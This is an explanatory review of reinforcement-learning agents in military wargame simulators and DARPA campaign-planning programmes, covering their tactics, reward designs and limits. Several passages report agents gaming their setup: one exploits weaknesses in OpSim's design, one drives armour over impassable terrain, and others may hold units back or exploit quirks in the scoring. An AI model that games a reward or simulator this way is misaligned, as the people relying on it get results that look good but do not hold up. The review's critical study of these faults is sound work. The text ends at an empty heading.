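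*Data-Driven Distributed Common Operational Picture from Heterogeneous Platforms using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a study of teams of learning agents, uses a smaller version of the Tiger Claw scenario. Its map is labeled as having five Blue units against six Red. At that size, the scenario tests coordination between a few units and is further from brigade command than the original.

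### The first OpSim agents

In OpSim, Goecks and colleagues compared their agent with a rule-based commander that military experts had written from Army doctrine. They trained the agent for 44 hours on 212,000 simulated battles, kept the version with Blue's highest average score, and ran 100 test battles. The rule-based commander lost about 4 Blue units per battle and destroyed 5.4 Red ones. The agent lost 0.4 and destroyed 8.4, raising the number of Red units destroyed per Blue unit lost from about 1.4 to 21.

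Narayanan and colleagues had published slightly different figures a few months earlier. Their agent trained on 175,000 battles in 37 hours and cut Blue losses from about 4 to 0.5. The two results agree closely but may not be independent. Both agents trained with 39 parallel workers and completed battles at nearly the same rate, so the later figures could come from a continuation of the same run.

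The agent won by fighting only with its tank companies and infantry fighting vehicles, its most lethal ground units, and keeping its vulnerable units away from Red, which most officers would find sensible. It is less clear whether the agent completed its mission, because the researchers reported losses but not how often Blue seized its objectives. A force that keeps half its units out of the battle may have favorable loss figures but fail to hold Objective Lion.

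A penalty for distance from the goal should have discouraged the agent from holding units back. However, Narayanan and colleagues mention a "no goal reward" update before their 175,000-battle run. This may mean that they switched off the penalty, although their list of rewards still includes it. Without it, the agent would have lost no points for holding units back.

Blue averaged 195 points per battle in the later run, which the printed formula can't produce if it counts each loss once. Destroying 8.4 Red units should earn 8.4 points, or 12.6 if the agent damages each one first, and the distance penalty can only lower the total. The simulator may have awarded points for each destroyed unit again at every later step, or it may have added together a separate score for every Blue unit.

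Under the first explanation, a Red unit destroyed at step 10 of a 300-step battle would earn points another 290 times, while one destroyed at step 290 would earn them only 10 more times. An agent scored this way would have a strong incentive to strike as early as possible, whatever the military situation.

Training in OpSim also revealed faults in the simulator. In *Deep reinforcement learning to assist command and control*, Park, Vindiola and colleagues (2022) found that their agent exploited weaknesses in OpSim's design. Goecks and colleagues likewise saw an early agent drive armoured vehicles over impassable terrain, and they worried that agents would sacrifice units for a higher final score.

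### A million battles

*Peering Through the Fog of War* (Park, Logie and colleagues, 2022) gives the most detailed account of how an agent's tactics developed. The researchers trained an OpSim agent for two weeks on about a million battles, using 100 parallel workers, and made videos of its play at four points in training.

Each side had 13 units, but Blue's had more equipment, in line with the old rule that an attacker needs about three times the defender's strength. Red followed a human-written plan. Red could also learn in OpSim, but then each side kept adapting to the other, which made the results hard to analyse.

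The researchers had changed the score since the earlier runs. It still rewarded destroying Red and penalised Blue losses, but now only units with an assigned goal lost points for being far from it. Units without a goal lost points for moving. The operation order specified which goals to capture in each phase, so the agent only had to work out how to reach them and whom to fight on the way.

At the start of training, Blue's units wandered from their starting area in all directions. The software blocked a unit from firing unless it had properly detected a target, so the units didn't fire at random.

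By about 30,000 battles, the agent had learned to attack with its platoon of Apache helicopters. The ground units still weren't reaching their goals, but the helicopters were destroying the Red units in their way.

After 420,000 battles, the agent was also using artillery. A tank company advanced towards Red's headquarters and called for fire from the guns behind it. The helicopters, tanks and artillery now worked together, while other units moved towards their assigned goals.

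The last tactic had appeared by about 950,000 battles. A tank company took a northern route around Red and attacked its artillery, which was one of the main threats to Blue. The route and the timing of the fight at the objective Lion East both differed from the human-written Blue plan. The helicopters still led the attack. In ten test runs, Blue destroyed all of Red's forces and reached its objectives. Its scouts and a tank platoon took losses, at rates below 20%.

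Learning by trial and error may explain the order in which these tactics appeared, though Park and colleagues didn't test this. A helicopter can fly straight over the wadi, so even clumsy early attempts will sometimes reach a target and earn points. Artillery support takes two units, one to find the target and another to fire at it. The northern route takes a long series of moves that earn little until the company reaches Red's guns, and an agent acting nearly at random would rarely complete it.

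The northern route is the best example from Tiger Claw of a plan the staff had not written down. It is also quite conventional, since an officer would recognise at once the idea of going around the enemy to destroy its artillery. Park and colleagues reasonably present it as an alternative for a commander to consider. Their claim that such strategies are free of human bias is harder to accept, because people chose the objectives, the score and Red's plan, and all three influenced what the agent learned.

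The main reason for caution is that Red's plan was fixed, so the agent had nearly a million battles to learn where Red's artillery would be and which approaches Red would leave open. Park and colleagues say that the tank company went north to avoid detection, but a video shows only where it went. One way to check would be to move Red's artillery or put scouts in the north and see whether the company still took the same route, but they published no such test. They did suggest using the agent's plan to improve Red's, and a Red commander who had seen it would presumably guard the north.

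The agent may have relied on helicopters because Red had no air defences. Narayanan and colleagues list air defences among Blue's units but not among Red's. If Red had none in the later run either, sending the Apaches first was probably a good choice in this scenario but a risky one against a real mechanised force. The earlier OpSim agent had fought only with tanks and infantry fighting vehicles. Between the two runs, the researchers changed both the score and the information the agent received, and either change could have altered its choice of weapon. With only one long run, nobody can tell how much of the difference was due to chance.

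Park and colleagues also acknowledge that the terrain and equipment never varied during training, and that the agent always knew the state of every Blue unit, which a real headquarters would not know. They were already training a Red agent in OpSim when they published. In 2024, however, papers by Dabholkar and colleagues and by Goecks and Waytowich used the *StarCraft II* version, with a Red that followed fixed rules.

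## What did agents learn in other land, air and sea simulations?

The Tiger Claw agents had one mission on one map, so the tactics they learned may not carry over to other battles. Researchers in the United States, Britain and Germany have since trained agents in several other simulators. Most of these battles involve far fewer units than Tiger Claw, and none involves many more, but they differ enough in terrain, weapons and scoring to show which tactics recur.

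### Battles with a known best plan

An agent's plan for a large battle is hard to judge because nobody knows the best one. In their master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, *Using Convolution Neural Networks to Develop Robust Combat Behaviors Through Reinforcement Learning*, Cannon and Goericke (2021) avoided this problem by choosing battles small enough to solve by hand. They used Atlatl, the hexagon-based game in which Black and Darken later trained their manager. Each piece nominally represents a regiment, but most of the battles have two or three Blue units against one or two Red ones, so the agent's decisions are tactical.

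In the simplest battle, two Blue infantry units attack one Red unit on a seven-by-seven hexagon board. Every unit starts with a strength of 100. Each shot reduces the target's strength by half of the shooter's current strength, and a unit that falls below 50 leaves the game. Red does not move and fires at any Blue unit next to it.

Blue's best plan is to move both its units up on the same turn. If one moves up alone, Red hits it for 50 points, the Blue unit hits back for 25, and Red's next shot removes it. If both move up together, Red can hit only one of them. The undamaged unit then hits Red for 50 points and the damaged one for 25, which is enough to remove Red.

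Cannon and Goericke trained five agents separately on this battle, for 2 million steps each. Three found the best plan after a few thousand steps. A fourth found it early but lost it around 600,000 steps, and the fifth never learned to bring up its second unit. With random starting positions, no agent played all ten of its test battles perfectly, even after 5 million steps.

In a larger battle, with two Blue units against two Red ones, all five agents learned to attack one enemy together and then the other. When three Blue units faced two Red ones, one of which was already weakened, the best plan was for two units to attack the stronger enemy while the third attacked the weaker. Four of the five agents learned this from fixed starting positions. The fifth used the same two units for both attacks and left the third idle.

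Boron, whose earlier experiments the thesis extends, had found that an agent's choice between these plans could depend on the discount factor, which has no military meaning. In his version of the three-against-two battle, an agent trained with a discount factor above 0.98 sent all three units against the stronger enemy and then the weaker one. Below 0.98, the agent split its force to finish sooner.

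The value of a city had an even larger effect. Cannon and Goericke added one city hexagon to the two-against-one battle and varied how many points Blue earned for each turn it held the city.

| Points per turn for the city | Best plan | Agents that learned it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Attack Red together and ignore the city | 5 of 5 |
| 20 | Attack Red, then occupy the city | 3 of 5 |
| 60 | Bypass Red and occupy the city | 5 of 5 |

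At 20 points, the best plan also depended on which Blue unit Red shot first. If Red hit the unit nearer the city, that unit left at once to occupy the city, and the undamaged unit finished off Red alone. If Red hit the other unit, both stayed to fight. Three agents learned this plan, which makes sensible use of a damaged unit. The other two went straight to the city and never learned to fight first, which would have earned them about 60 more points.

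The reward function also didn't always penalize agents for damage to their own units. The game's score deducts two points for every point of strength Blue loses, but in training the agents received a turn's score only when it was positive, multiplied in most of the battles by the fraction of Blue units still alive. Damage that didn't destroy a unit could therefore leave the reward unchanged. In the three-against-two battle, some agents at times coordinated their attack badly and ended with a weaker force, yet earned the same reward.

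Small changes could also stop an agent from using what it had learned. Cannon and Goericke trained five agents on the two-against-one battle in the middle of the board, then moved the whole formation to other positions. The agents attacked as before in odd-numbered columns but wandered at random in even-numbered ones, although the battle was the same.

Similarly, when Cannon and Goericke trained a Red agent against a Blue agent that had trained against a stationary enemy, Blue took random actions once Red began to move. They then trained another Blue agent against a Red unit that sometimes moved at random, and trained three Red agents against this new Blue agent. One Red agent went to meet Blue in the city and usually won, although it was outnumbered and Blue had cover, because Blue often failed to shoot back. The other two moved onto rough ground, which gave them cover, and never attacked.

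Cannon and Goericke conclude that their agents learned "robust tactical behaviors". That description fits the battles the agents had practised, where the best agents matched the hand-calculated results, but it doesn't fit an agent that fails when the battle is shifted by one column. The school's later research, including *Mastering the Digital Art of War*, turned to hierarchical reinforcement learning.

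### Getting past air defences

Aircraft attacking ground targets usually have to deal first with the missiles protecting those targets. In *Air Dominance Through Machine Learning*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) trained agents on highly simplified missions of this kind for RAND, an American research organisation. They used the Advanced Framework for Simulation, Integration, and Modeling, a standard US Department of Defense combat simulator.

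The agents learned to cooperate. Strike aircraft attacking a missile site took advantage of a jammer, which interferes with enemy radar, or a decoy, which draws enemy fire. Pilots use the same tactic, so it is sound in principle. RAND presented it as evidence that agents can learn teamwork, and did not claim that the plans were ready for real missions.

Zhang and colleagues warned that training could collapse, with an agent losing what it had learned, although the PPO algorithm reduced this danger. They didn't know how much computing power a realistic mission with dozens of aircraft against dozens of missile sites would need. They also warned that the choice of reward function could change an agent's behaviour drastically and unexpectedly, so designers had to express risk and intent accurately in the score.

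Such plans are difficult to check against experience. Real missions against air defences provide far less data than machine learning normally uses, and almost all of those missions succeeded, so the record contains few examples of the failures an agent most needs to avoid. RAND's *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters* instead compares AI with the established mathematical methods of operations research, on problems that include routing a group of aircraft through enemy airspace. A learned route may be better than an untrained agent's but still worse than one a conventional program can calculate.

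AGILE, HRL Laboratories' air-combat project for DARPA, aimed to achieve human-level play and learn "human-like strategies" without human-labelled data. These aims may conflict, since rewarding an agent for winning does not encourage it to fly like a human pilot. HRL's 2019 announcement came at the start of the project and included no results.

The most detailed account of air tactics comes from Britain. Frazer-Nash, an engineering consultancy, built the Red Force Response tool for the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) to show a Blue commander what an enemy might do. *Using AI in Wargaming Simulation as a Multi-Domain Decision Support Tool*, a NATO conference paper by Chance, Pender and colleagues from 2024 or later, describes two battles in which the tool's agent commands Red.

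In the air battle, eight Blue armoured units advance on two bridges, and Red must destroy them before they capture the bridges. Blue also has six surface-to-air missile systems, four fighters, a strike aircraft, a communications jammer and a command post. Red has 12 aircraft: three to attack vehicles, four to attack air defences, four fighters and one for electronic warfare. It also has four armoured units, a frigate, a command post, and a reconnaissance satellite with a ground station. The battle lasts up to an hour in an area of 200 by 100 km.

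Each Red unit earns 1 point for every Blue unit it destroys. When the last Blue armoured unit is gone, every surviving Red unit earns another point. A small continuous penalty discourages delay. Chance and colleagues deliberately rewarded results and left the method to the agent, so it could find unfamiliar plans.

The agent trained for 17,587 episodes, or 40 million steps, in less than 16 hours. It won 91% of 200 test battles, while a plan written by a person won 27%. The gap is too large to be due to chance, but some of it may come from the agent's ability to react during the battle, which a fixed plan lacks.

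The agent's aircraft waited at the edge of Blue's missile range until all four anti-air-defence aircraft could attack together. They concentrated so that they faced fewer missile systems at once, and they destroyed air defences before the strike aircraft attacked the armour. A military planner would recognise these tactics. Waiting was easier than it would be in a real war, however, because the simulator, RET (Rapid Exploratory modelling Toolset), doesn't model fuel.

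Red's fighters gathered in the southwest, where they shot down the Blue strike aircraft sent to destroy the satellite ground station. Chance and colleagues believe the agent had learned that it won more often when the satellite kept reporting enemy positions. This would be impressive, since the score gives no points for protecting the station. But the Blue aircraft was worth a point, like any other unit, so the fighters may just have learned where to find it. Testing whether the fighters still went southwest without the ground station would help distinguish the two explanations.

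The developers warned that a real Red commander might find the agent's risks unacceptable, though they did not specify which ones. They still thought Blue should prepare for such a plan. The reward function makes risk-taking likely because it deducts nothing for a lost aircraft. The agent only misses out on that aircraft's share of the final point and credit for anything it might have destroyed later.

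### Defending a coast

In the second British battle, Red defends a small coastal area in *Command: Modern Operations*, the commercial wargame that the US Air Force used for its 2021 competition. Blue attacks with a frigate and 44 tanks, which advance in two groups. Red has a frigate of the same class, six F-35C fighters and four howitzers. Blue always follows the same plan and captures the area within an hour if Red does nothing.

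Chance and colleagues say Red can win only by concentrating its guided bombs on Blue's land forces. Those forces are a favourable target for Red because the only anti-aircraft missiles listed for Blue are on its frigate.

At each step, a Red unit earns 0.5 points for moving or 5 for attacking. Victory earns 100 points plus one for each step remaining out of 10,800, so a win at step 1,000 earns 9,900 points and a win at the last step earns 100. The table totals these rewards for one unit, assuming every unit receives the victory points.

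| Red wins at step | Victory points | Total if the unit moved at every step | Total if the unit attacked at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9,900 | 10,400 | 14,900 |
| 5,000 | 5,900 | 8,400 | 30,900 |
| 10,800 | 100 | 5,500 | 54,100 |

A unit that mostly moves scores more by winning quickly, because each extra step takes 1 point off the victory bonus and adds only 0.5 for moving. A unit that attacks on more than one step in nine scores more by prolonging the battle, because its attacks add more points than the delay removes.

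Limited ammunition probably prevents this. If only attacks that use a weapon count, an F-35C with its ten missiles and bombs can earn at most 50 points from attacking, and a howitzer with the listed 280 rounds can earn 1,400. Both figures are far below the 9,900 points for a win at step 1,000. If the simulator also rewards attack orders after ammunition runs out, the fast-win bonus doesn't outweigh the attack rewards.

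The bonus also favours defenders that destroy the attackers quickly, which earns them thousands of points. They earn almost nothing for a victory won by holding the coast until time runs out, though a real defender might be content with that outcome.

Discounting could make this pressure much weaker. Chance and colleagues left most of the training software's settings at their defaults, and the default discount factor is 0.99. At that value, a win 1,000 steps away adds only about 0.43 points to the agent's expected reward, less than the reward for a single move, so the bonus would matter only when victory was near. But the paper lists a "reward horizon" of 10,800 steps, which may mean that the developers chose a higher discount factor for this battle.

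Chance and colleagues also tried rewarding the agent for curiosity. A second neural network predicts what the battle will look like after each action, and the agent earns more the further the prediction is from what happens. The predictor learns too, so familiar situations gradually stop earning points and the agent has to look for new ones. Because an aircraft could earn this reward by flying far from the battle, they added a penalty for leaving the area.

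Three agents each trained for 10.8 million steps on this battle and were compared over 500 test battles. The agent with both ordinary and curiosity rewards won 85%. If the reported gaps are percentage points, the agent with only ordinary rewards won about 67%, and the one with only curiosity rewards about 71%.

Oddly, the curiosity agent earned nothing for winning but still won slightly more often than the agent that was rewarded for it. Attacking may have produced surprising situations and so earned curiosity points. The battle may also have been easy to win by accident, with six fighters facing tanks that had no anti-aircraft missiles. Results for an agent that acted at random would help to settle this, but the comparison covers only the three trained agents.

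The average reward for military objectives stayed roughly constant during training, even though the agent with both rewards improved its win rate. If each win earned thousands of points, the average should have risen sharply. The later wins may have come so slowly that they earned little, or the way the developers scaled the figures may have hidden the increase.

Chance and colleagues say that novel winning strategies emerged in both simulators, but they describe tactics only for the air battle. The agent learned to defend this coast against this attack, winning 85% of the time. Readers can't tell from that figure whether it bombed the tanks as they approached, attacked the frigate first or used a tactic no officer would have considered.

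The US Army's Engineer Research and Development Center has also trained Red agents for a wargame at sea. *Artificial intelligence (AI)–enabled wargaming agent training* (Rinuado, Leonard and Morey, 2024) describes the center's agents from fiscal year 2021 as capable of "credible behavior" and looks for ways to improve that behaviour and the wargame itself. A planner who wants to rehearse against a believable enemy needs an agent that acts as a real navy might, and the agent with the highest score may not do that.

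### Testing a battalion's plan

In the German project ReLeGSim, a person writes the plan and the agent carries it out so that planners can see where the plan fails. Airbus Defence and Space developed the simulator with German Army officers, including Stefan Göricke, who had co-written the Atlatl thesis as a student. *Advancing Military Decision Support* (Möbius, Kallfass et al., 2025) describes its use for battalion operations in which one side tries to capture an area and the other tries to hold it. The agent commands companies, with up to seven units on each side.

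The agent first learned to fight without a plan. It received a small reward for moving towards the target, a small penalty for moving away, and a large reward for capturing the target in time. The large reward also depended on how many of its units survived. The first exercise had one attacker and no defenders, and later ones added units to both sides. Reaching the last of the 14 difficulty levels took 12 days on one high-end graphics card and 60 processors.

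Next, the developers gave the agent plans to follow. A planner draws arrows on a map, marks each attack as main, supporting or suppressing, and can specify a flanking move or artillery support. The agent then picks a company and tells it to wait, move, take up a defensive position, observe or call for fire. If the attacker has more than three units, one can be a reserve with no assigned plan.

Möbius and colleagues found it harder to make their agent follow a plan than to make it fight. They first tried a hierarchy like a real chain of command, but the lower-level units struggled to reconcile their orders with their own tactical situation. They then added rewards for staying near the planned route and penalties for leaving it. The reward function grew to more than 200 lines of code with competing goals, and the agent still didn't follow the plan reliably. They finally succeeded with action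 masking, which prevented the agent from choosing moves that broke the plan.

To test a plan, the developers have the agent carry it out as an "intelligent executor", while the opposing side follows its own plan strictly. The agent can still choose when to move, where to take cover near its route and when to call for artillery. The developers run many battles with varied starting conditions, then compare success rates, losses and time taken. Maps of where the units went and fought help show where a plan fails.

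This design makes failure more informative than success. If a well-trained agent with some freedom can't make a plan work against an opponent that never adapts, the plan probably has a serious weakness. A win could mean that the plan is good or that the opponent was too rigid to exploit its faults.

Möbius and colleagues also looked at which routes the agent preferred when it fought without a plan, and wrote plans based on them. They argue that separating planning from execution allows the agent to assess plans objectively, but that is doubtful when the plan is based on the same agent's behavior in the same simulator. If the simulator makes a forest too easy to cross, the agent will prefer to go through the forest, the planner will choose that route, and the test will show that it works.

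The developers report success rates and losses for each difficulty level and compare three plans on maps. They don't describe any specific strategy the agent settled on or weakness it exposed. They considered the method effective but wanted to improve the agent's grasp of military doctrine. Their next projects connect a language model to a military simulator and extend the planning system to drone swarms.

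### Which tactics recur

The agents' most common tactic was to have several units arrive or attack at the same time. Atlatl's infantry did it to limit the enemy's free shots, and the British agent's aircraft did it against missile systems. In Tiger Claw, the helicopters, tanks and artillery also came to work together. Officers have long taught the same principle, so the agents may have learned something true about combat. But the tactic also has an advantage in these simulators because a defender has a limited number of shots and can't hit every unit that arrives at once. In Atlatl, a few lines of arithmetic are enough to show this advantage.

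Agents in several simulators also weakened the enemy's most dangerous weapons before or during the main attack. RAND's strike aircraft worked with jammers or decoys, the British agent attacked air defences before armour, and the later Tiger Claw agent sent tanks around Red to reach its artillery. The designers encouraged this tactic in the air battles by giving RAND's aircraft missions to suppress air defences and arming four of the British agent's aircraft with weapons that could hit only air defences. The Tiger Claw tanks had other targets available, so their detour is better evidence that an agent found the tactic itself.

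Other choices depended on the scenario. The British fighters went southwest because a particular enemy aircraft went there. Atlatl's agents attacked Red when the city was worth nothing, but went past Red when the city was worth 60 points a turn. Two of the three Red agents in the same game took cover and never attacked. Agents that attacked used fairly similar methods across simulators, but whether they attacked depended heavily on the points available and on the opponent.

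## How do campaign-scale planning engines work, and what have they shown?

The agents in these experiments commanded small forces, partly because training takes many battles and detailed simulators run slowly. The problem is far worse for a campaign, which may involve thousands of units and last for months. DARPA opened SCEPTER (Strategic Chaos Engine for Planning, Tactics, Experimentation and Resiliency) in 2022 to find out whether a computer could search through whole campaigns fast enough to help human planners. In Breaking Defense's *3 ways DARPA aims to tame ‘strategic chaos’ with AI*, DARPA programme manager Aaron Kofford said that "engine" refers to chess engines, which analyse a player's games and suggest better moves. He called SCEPTER "a pretty crazy idea" and said his team still didn't know whether it could work.

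### How SCEPTER searches for plans

Planners trust certain detailed military simulators, but these are too slow to play thousands of campaigns. SCEPTER therefore uses a surrogate model, which is simplified and much faster. Simulated agents with goals but no script fight in the surrogate repeatedly, sometimes with their communications jammed or cut off, and the engine searches for the courses of action that score best. According to DARPA's *SCEPTER*, a few of the best then go to a trusted detailed simulator and to human reviewers.

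DARPA claims that this search runs 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than real time in scenarios with up to 10,000 agents. At those speeds, a 30-day campaign would take between 26 seconds and a little over four minutes. DARPA doesn't describe the scenarios or the computers, or say whether the largest scenarios reached the highest speeds.

These speeds would make a big difference to trial-and-error learning. The OpSim agent that learned to go around Red's northern flank needed about a million battles, run on 100 parallel workers. With 100 copies of a surrogate, a million 30-day campaigns would take 30 days at the lower speed and three days at the higher one.

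Some of the speed comes from ignoring most of the possible interactions between units. A simulation with 10,000 agents has about 50 million pairs, but if each agent can affect only its 20 nearest neighbours, the computer has to consider at most 200,000. DARPA lists this kind of local interaction among its methods. It suits infantry in a town better than long-range missiles, which can hit a unit hundreds of kilometres away.

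DARPA also lists "linear combinations of small groups of agents", which means calculating each small group's effects separately and adding them up. This can miss the benefit of attacking together. In Cannon and Goericke's simplest battle, one Blue unit attacking alone was destroyed, while two attacking on the same turn won. A surrogate that put those two units in different groups and added the results would predict two defeats.

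Even a fast simulation can't try everything a commander might do, because the options aren't limited to a short, clearly defined list like the legal moves in chess. Kofford therefore wanted experts to narrow the search before the computer began, and DARPA hired three contractors to try different ways of doing this.

### Three ways to narrow the search

Charles River Analytics' MERLINS-STAFF is the one SCEPTER project that clearly uses reinforcement learning, since its full name begins with "Meta-Reinforcement Learning System". Meta-reinforcement learning usually means training an agent on many tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. The company combines learning with symbolic reasoning, in which people supply explicit rules and categories. Michael Harradon, who leads the project, compared this to a driver at a junction, who chooses between left, right and straight on without considering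 every possible angle.

Harradon, Golan and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Driven Course of Action Generation Using Neuro-symbolic Methods*, describe an agent that works this way. They wrote a small programming language whose terms stand for meaningful observations and actions, and the agent's neural network makes its choices in those terms. If the language offered ten manoeuvres for a whole group of six units, such as escorting a convoy or blocking a strait, the agent would compare ten options instead of about 118,000 joint moves on a hexagon board. A planner could also read the resulting plan more easily than a long list of coordinates. However, the agent can't find a plan that the language can't express, such as a withdrawal if the language has no term for one.

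Harradon and colleagues tested the method on standard control problems from OpenAI Gym, a public collection of tasks for learning agents, and then in *StarCraft II*, which they had extended with ships, submarines and support functions. Their surrogate ran about 10,000 times faster than real time, at the bottom of the range that DARPA claims. The paper's abstract also reports that the language greatly reduced the number of possible actions and made the plans interpretable. The only number in the abstract is the surrogate's speed, and it gives no win rates, losses or comparison with human planners to show whether the plans were good.

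The paper probably describes work from SCEPTER, since Harradon leads both efforts and the methods match. Charles River says that in SCEPTER's first phase it played games longer than a day and cut training time by a factor of 1,000. It doesn't say whether that was a day of simulated or real time, or what training time it used for comparison. If the comparison was with an agent that took two months to train, the new time would be about an hour and a half. The company has reported the speedup only in a press release.

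Parallax Advanced Research, a non-profit organisation, asks experts to draw a scenario as a network in which each box is a situation and arrows lead to whatever could plausibly happen next. People give each situation a positive or negative value, and a program runs through the network many times to learn which paths turn out well. A retired Air Force master sergeant drew one of Parallax's military scenarios, which contains almost a thousand events.

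This makes the search much smaller. If every event has three possible sequels, a story 12 events long can unfold in about 531,000 ways, few enough for a computer to check them all. But the plans can only combine steps that somebody has already drawn. Van Parunak, a Parallax scientist, illustrated the method with the nursery rhyme about Miss Muffet, whom a spider frightens away from her food. She could run away, keep eating, squash the spider or eat it. A network drawn by someone who never thought of eating the spider would leave that option out.

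Parallax is building on an existing simulator, SCAMP, which it describes in Potomac Officers Club's *Parallax Awarded DARPA Analytic Engine R&D Contract* as a realistic model of how people make decisions. The search, as Parunak describes it, resembles reinforcement learning because the program learns from repeated trials and scored outcomes. But he didn't use the term, and a program can find good paths through a network without training a policy. When a new weapon appears, an expert may also have to redraw part of the network by hand, a problem that the Army Research Laboratory hoped learning would remove.

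The third contractor, the arms company BAE Systems, takes one of the simulators that the Defense Department has refined over decades, runs it many times and records what happens. A machine-learning program then uses the records to build a simplified version of the simulator that should keep the important behaviour and drop minor details. BAE calls this a "tailorable abstraction" because experts can adjust it for different purposes. The simplified version runs fast enough to produce the large amounts of data that another learning program needs to find good plans.

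BAE's Marco Pravia compared the system to a chess program that improves by playing millions of games, which suggests reinforcement learning. But BAE could also use other search methods, and European Security & Defence's *DARPA contracts BAE Systems to develop advanced autonomy system* (2023) describes the system only as "machine-learning-backed". BAE's partners include João Hespanha, an expert in control and multi-agent systems, and Igor Mezić, whose company AIMdyn applies mathematics to engineering problems.

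BAE has received the most money. BAE Systems (2023) announced an $8.3 million contract for the first phase, and Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to develop computer-aided battle planning to find opportunities and weaknesses* reported another $12 million for the second, in which BAE was to keep re-evaluating war plans as conditions in the theatre changed. Together with Parallax's $4.4 million and Charles River's $13.9 million, these contracts come to $38.6 million. DARPA reportedly planned to spend $39 million on the programme, so there are probably no other large contracts.

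### What a surrogate can get wrong

A plan may rank first in a surrogate because the surrogate leaves out whatever would have defeated it. Pravia acknowledged that human experts have to judge which details can safely be left out.

A Blue division has to capture a port within ten days. It scores 100 points for taking the port and loses 1 point for each vehicle destroyed and 5 for each day the operation lasts. Its vehicles carry enough fuel for 300 km. The detailed simulator tracks fuel, but the surrogate doesn't.

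| Plan | Result in the surrogate | Score | Result in the detailed simulator | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack along the direct road (150 km) | Port taken in 2 days, 40 vehicles lost | 50 | The same | 50 |
| Drive around the defences (400 km), stopping two days to refuel | Port taken in 6 days, 10 vehicles lost | 60 | The same | 60 |
| Drive around the defences without stopping | Port taken in 4 days, 10 vehicles lost | 70 | Out of fuel 100 km short, port not taken, 30 vehicles lost | −80 |

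The surrogate ranks the disastrous non-stop drive first. This does little harm with only three plans, because the detailed simulator reveals the mistake and the planners choose the drive with a refuelling stop.

A real search would produce many versions of each plan, with slightly different routes and timings. Suppose 200 versions of the non-stop drive score more than 60 in the surrogate, and the engine sends its ten best plans to the detailed simulator. All ten run out of fuel, and the best workable plan is never tested because it ranks 201st. A faster surrogate doesn't solve this problem and may make it worse, since the engine could search more plans and find 2,000 versions of the same unworkable one.

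The surrogate can also make the engine miss a good plan. A raid on Red's fuel depot might stop its whole army, but it achieves nothing in a surrogate that doesn't model fuel. The engine would discard the raid early, so the detailed simulator would never test it.

A further weakness of BAE's approach is that its surrogate learns from recorded runs of the original simulator, so it should be less accurate for battles unlike those in the records. DARPA wants "novel and surprising" plans, which will often lead to such battles. The search may therefore favour unusual plans because the surrogate overestimates how well they would work.

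Checking plans in the detailed simulator helps only if that simulator includes what the surrogate left out. The British air-battle simulator, RET, doesn't model fuel either, so the non-stop drive might succeed there too. Human reviewers would then have to notice the exploit. The enemy's behaviour is even harder to check than fuel. DARPA (2023), writing about military robots and drones, warned that it is often impossible to model an adversary's real-world behaviour precisely. If the surrogate and the detailed simulator both make Red too passive in the same way, a reckless plan can do well in both.

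As a precaution, developers could model fuel in the surrogate after the first failures and search again. They could also use several surrogates that leave out different things. In 2023, DARPA's experts similarly proposed training robots across diverse, simple simulations, although developers conventionally prefer detailed ones. The engine could also send one plan of each kind to the detailed simulator, instead of the ten highest scorers. In the port example, that alone would save the refuelling plan.

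The most useful test of SCEPTER would be to count how many of the surrogate's best plans still worked in the detailed simulator. DARPA's description of the programme does not give this figure. Kofford said that military planners would judge whether the engines' output was useful. That is a reasonable test of a planning aid, but a plan can look useful to an experienced officer and still depend on an error in the surrogate.

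### DISCORD and Ender's Foundry

DARPA's newer programme, DISCORD (Disruption through Intelligent Strategies, Counter Options, and Resilient Defenses), asks for a range of plans from the start. DARPA held a briefing for possible bidders on 7 May 2026, published the solicitation on 15 May and set a deadline of 9 July. DARPA's *DISCORD* (2026) describes the goal as a "tactics engine" that combines live sensor data with detailed simulation and updates its suggestions as the situation changes. DISCORD is therefore a tactical programme linked to real operations, unlike SCEPTER, which was built for campaigns.

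DARPA wants "genuinely diverse strategies" rather than a single best solution, so that commanders can use their own judgement and the enemy can't predict what the commanders will do. Diverse strategies could be valuable when, for example, Blue can attack in the north or the south and Red can defend only one of them.

| | Red defends the north | Red defends the south |
|---|---|---|
| Blue attacks in the north | 30% chance of success | 90% |
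| Blue attacks in the south | 80% | 20% |

An engine that assumes Red is equally likely to defend either side will recommend attacking in the north, where Blue succeeds 60% of the time on average, compared with 50% in the south. If Red has a similar engine, it can predict this choice, defend the north and cut Blue's chance of success to 30%. If Blue instead tosses a coin to choose where to attack, its chance is 55% wherever Red defends. This requires two workable plans, including one that an ordinary search would have discarded.

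Deciding when two plans are really different is harder. Ten plans could use ten different routes and all begin with the same missile strike. A logistics officer might consider them diverse, but a government trying to avoid a wider war would not. DARPA doesn't define diversity in its public description. A restricted addendum may define it, which bidders have to request, according to G2Xchange's *Disruption through Intelligent Strategies, Counter Options, and Resilient Defenses (DISCORD)*.

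DARPA's solicitation lists game theory and reduced-order modelling, which simplifies a physical model while keeping its main behaviour, so DISCORD will probably rely on surrogates too. It also lists model-predictive control, which uses a model to plan a short way ahead, carries out the first step, checks the result and plans again. Combined with live sensor data, this could catch some surrogate errors that would otherwise go unnoticed. For example, if the division's fuel gauges are falling faster than expected, the engine can change the plan before the tanks stop. It can't make that correction if the model doesn't include fuel, even with good data.

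DARPA doesn't list reinforcement learning for DISCORD, though bidders could still propose it. Whether the program provides evidence about reinforcement-learning agents will depend on what its contractors use.

The work has three parts: the strategy engine, cooperation between people and machines, and experiments in adapting plans during live events. Sweetspot's *Disruption through Intelligent Strategies, Counter Options, and Resilient Defenses (DISCORD)* (2026) adds that these experiments are to use live, virtual and constructive proving grounds, so they could eventually test the engine's suggestions with real equipment and human operators. DARPA also requires results that commanders can understand and check.

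DISCORD carries out part of Ender's Foundry, one of seven priority AI projects at the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. The department's *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance* describes Ender's Foundry in a single sentence, as a project to speed up AI-enabled simulation and the feedback between simulation, development and operations, to stay ahead of enemies who use AI. The department assigns campaign planning to a different project, Agent Network, which develops AI agents to support commanders. Future campaign planners may therefore come from Agent Network, and may have little to do with reinforcement learning in wargames.

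DARPA intends to choose several contractors for DISCORD but lists no awards or results on the programme's page. The programme will have two 12-month phases, so it would continue until the summer of 2028 even if work had begun the day after the July deadline.

### The strategies made public

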